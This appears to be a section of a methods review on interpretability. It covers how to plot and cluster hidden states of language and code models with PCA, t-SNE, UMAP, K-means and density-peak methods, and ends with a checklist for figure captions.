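Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, used PCA, t-SNE and UMAP to plot hidden states from general language models, including the 28-layer Qwen2-7B-Instruct. They gave the models logic and mathematics questions in English and four other natural languages, and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer.

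They report that all three kinds of plot agree with the cosine similarities they measured in the full space. The similarity between two translations of the same question rises to a plateau in the middle layers and falls towards the end. For English and Chinese versions of one set of logic questions in Llama 3 8B, it starts at 0.58, reaches 0.85 and ends at 0.36. The similarity between different questions in the same language follows roughly the opposite pattern.

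The agreement between t-SNE and UMAP adds little evidence, because both start from nearest neighbours and can share the same faults. PCA fails in different ways, so its agreement with them counts for more. The similarities are the strongest evidence, because they include unrelated questions as a comparison and average over 1,000 random draws. However, Shao and colleagues suspect that differences in tokenisation affect the similarities in the earliest layers.

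The comparison of translated snippets by Kargaran and colleagues is the closest counterpart for code among the studies in earlier sections. Their 581 snippets, each in seven languages, would give 4,067 points per layer for the same three reductions. It would be better to rename the variables separately in each version first.

### Finding groups without a plot

A researcher can also look for groups of vectors directly in the full space, which avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional layout but requires other choices. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) did this with a method they call CoCoA. They extracted the hidden state of every token in 30,000 programs at each layer of three code models, including CodeBERT, and grouped the vectors with K-means. This algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves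 each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

Some of the clusters had an obvious meaning. One contained `public`, `private` and `protected`, and another `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. The researchers counted a cluster as syntactically aligned if at least 90% of its tokens had the same syntax label. In CodeBERT's last layer, 328 of 350 clusters met this standard. Across the models, alignment was highest in the early and middle layers.

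K-means always returns K clusters, even when the data has no natural groups. Sharma and colleagues looked for a natural value of K, found no clear one and chose 350 by experiment. They also removed tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as `int` and semicolons, because these dominated the clusters. Most of the remaining tokens may well be identifiers, in which case even a random group could come close to the 90% standard. Shuffling the tokens among the clusters would show how many clusters reach that standard by chance, and clustering the layer-0 embeddings would show how many reach it without context.

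The researchers tested stability by editing the programs without changing what they do and measuring the overlap between the old and new clusters, where 1 means identical. The overlap averaged 0.71, but was about 0.67 after renaming identifiers and 0.53 after reordering statements. The overlap between two K-means runs on the same vectors with different starting centres would be a useful baseline, since it is rarely perfect either.

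Density-based methods don't need K in advance. Doimo, Serra and colleagues, in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, treat clusters as peaks in the density of the points. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension d, the number of directions in which the data vary locally, from how fast the distance to a point's neighbours grows between the 16th and the 32nd.
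2. Estimate the density at each point as 16 / (n V), where V is the volume of a d-dimensional ball that reaches its 16th neighbour.
3. Find the density peaks and merge any two whose difference from the saddle between them could be due to chance.

They applied this to 9,181 exam questions on 57 subjects and compared the clusters with the subjects using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. In Llama 3 8B, the index stayed below 0.27 when the prompt contained only the question, but reached 0.82 in an early layer when five solved examples came first. With examples in the prompt, the number of peaks fell from 60–70 in the first half of the model to 10–20 after layer 16.

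The examples came from a set with five per subject. If each question was given the examples for its own subject, the prompts within a subject shared much of their text, which would move their vectors closer together. A study of code should therefore use the same examples for every program, or vary them independently of the label.

The method depends on the neighbourhood size of 16 and on the significance threshold for merging, which Doimo and colleagues set to 1.6 standard errors. A stricter threshold merges more peaks. Plotting the number of clusters for several values of both settings would show which changes between layers are robust.

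Colouring a two-dimensional plot by clusters found in that same plot does not check it against the original vectors, because the colours will always look well separated. De Bodt and colleagues coloured their Wikipedia plots this way, but only to annotate them, and they warn against using such clusters for further analysis.

### Evidence for each claim and what to put in the caption

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
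|---|---|
| Clusters exist | Groups found in the full space, stable across seeds, settings and subsamples, with a cluster score well above that of data without groups |
| The clusters match a label | Agreement with the label above shuffled labels, and still present among programs of similar length and source |
| Layers differ | The same programs and settings at every layer, and a difference in full-space neighbours or probe scores that exceeds the variation between samples of programs |
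| A property is encoded | A probe on held-out programs that beats the simple baselines and a control task |
| The model learned the property in training | The same probe or cluster score, clearly higher than for an untrained copy of the model |
| Two groups are close together | Distances between the groups in the full space, compared with those between other groups |

Before publication, drawing the points in random order prevents the last group from hiding the others, and small, partly transparent dots make dense regions easier to see. The caption, or a methods note to which it refers, must state:

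- the model and version, the layer, the read-out position and whether the final normalisation was included;
- the number of points, how the researchers chose them and whether any are versions of the same program;
- the scaling, the distance measure and any earlier PCA, with the share of variance it kept;
- the reduction method and software version, with the perplexity or `n_neighbors`, `min_dist`, starting layout and seed;
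- how many other seeds and settings the researchers tried, and whether the same groups appeared;
- what the colours mean, where the labels came from and whether they influenced the layout or the choice of settings;
- the neighbour recall with its k and chance level or, for PCA, the variance explained by each axis;
- the full-space result that supports the claim, next to its value for shuffled labels or another suitable baseline;
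- for t-SNE and UMAP, a warning that cluster sizes and the distances between clusters have no reliable meaning.
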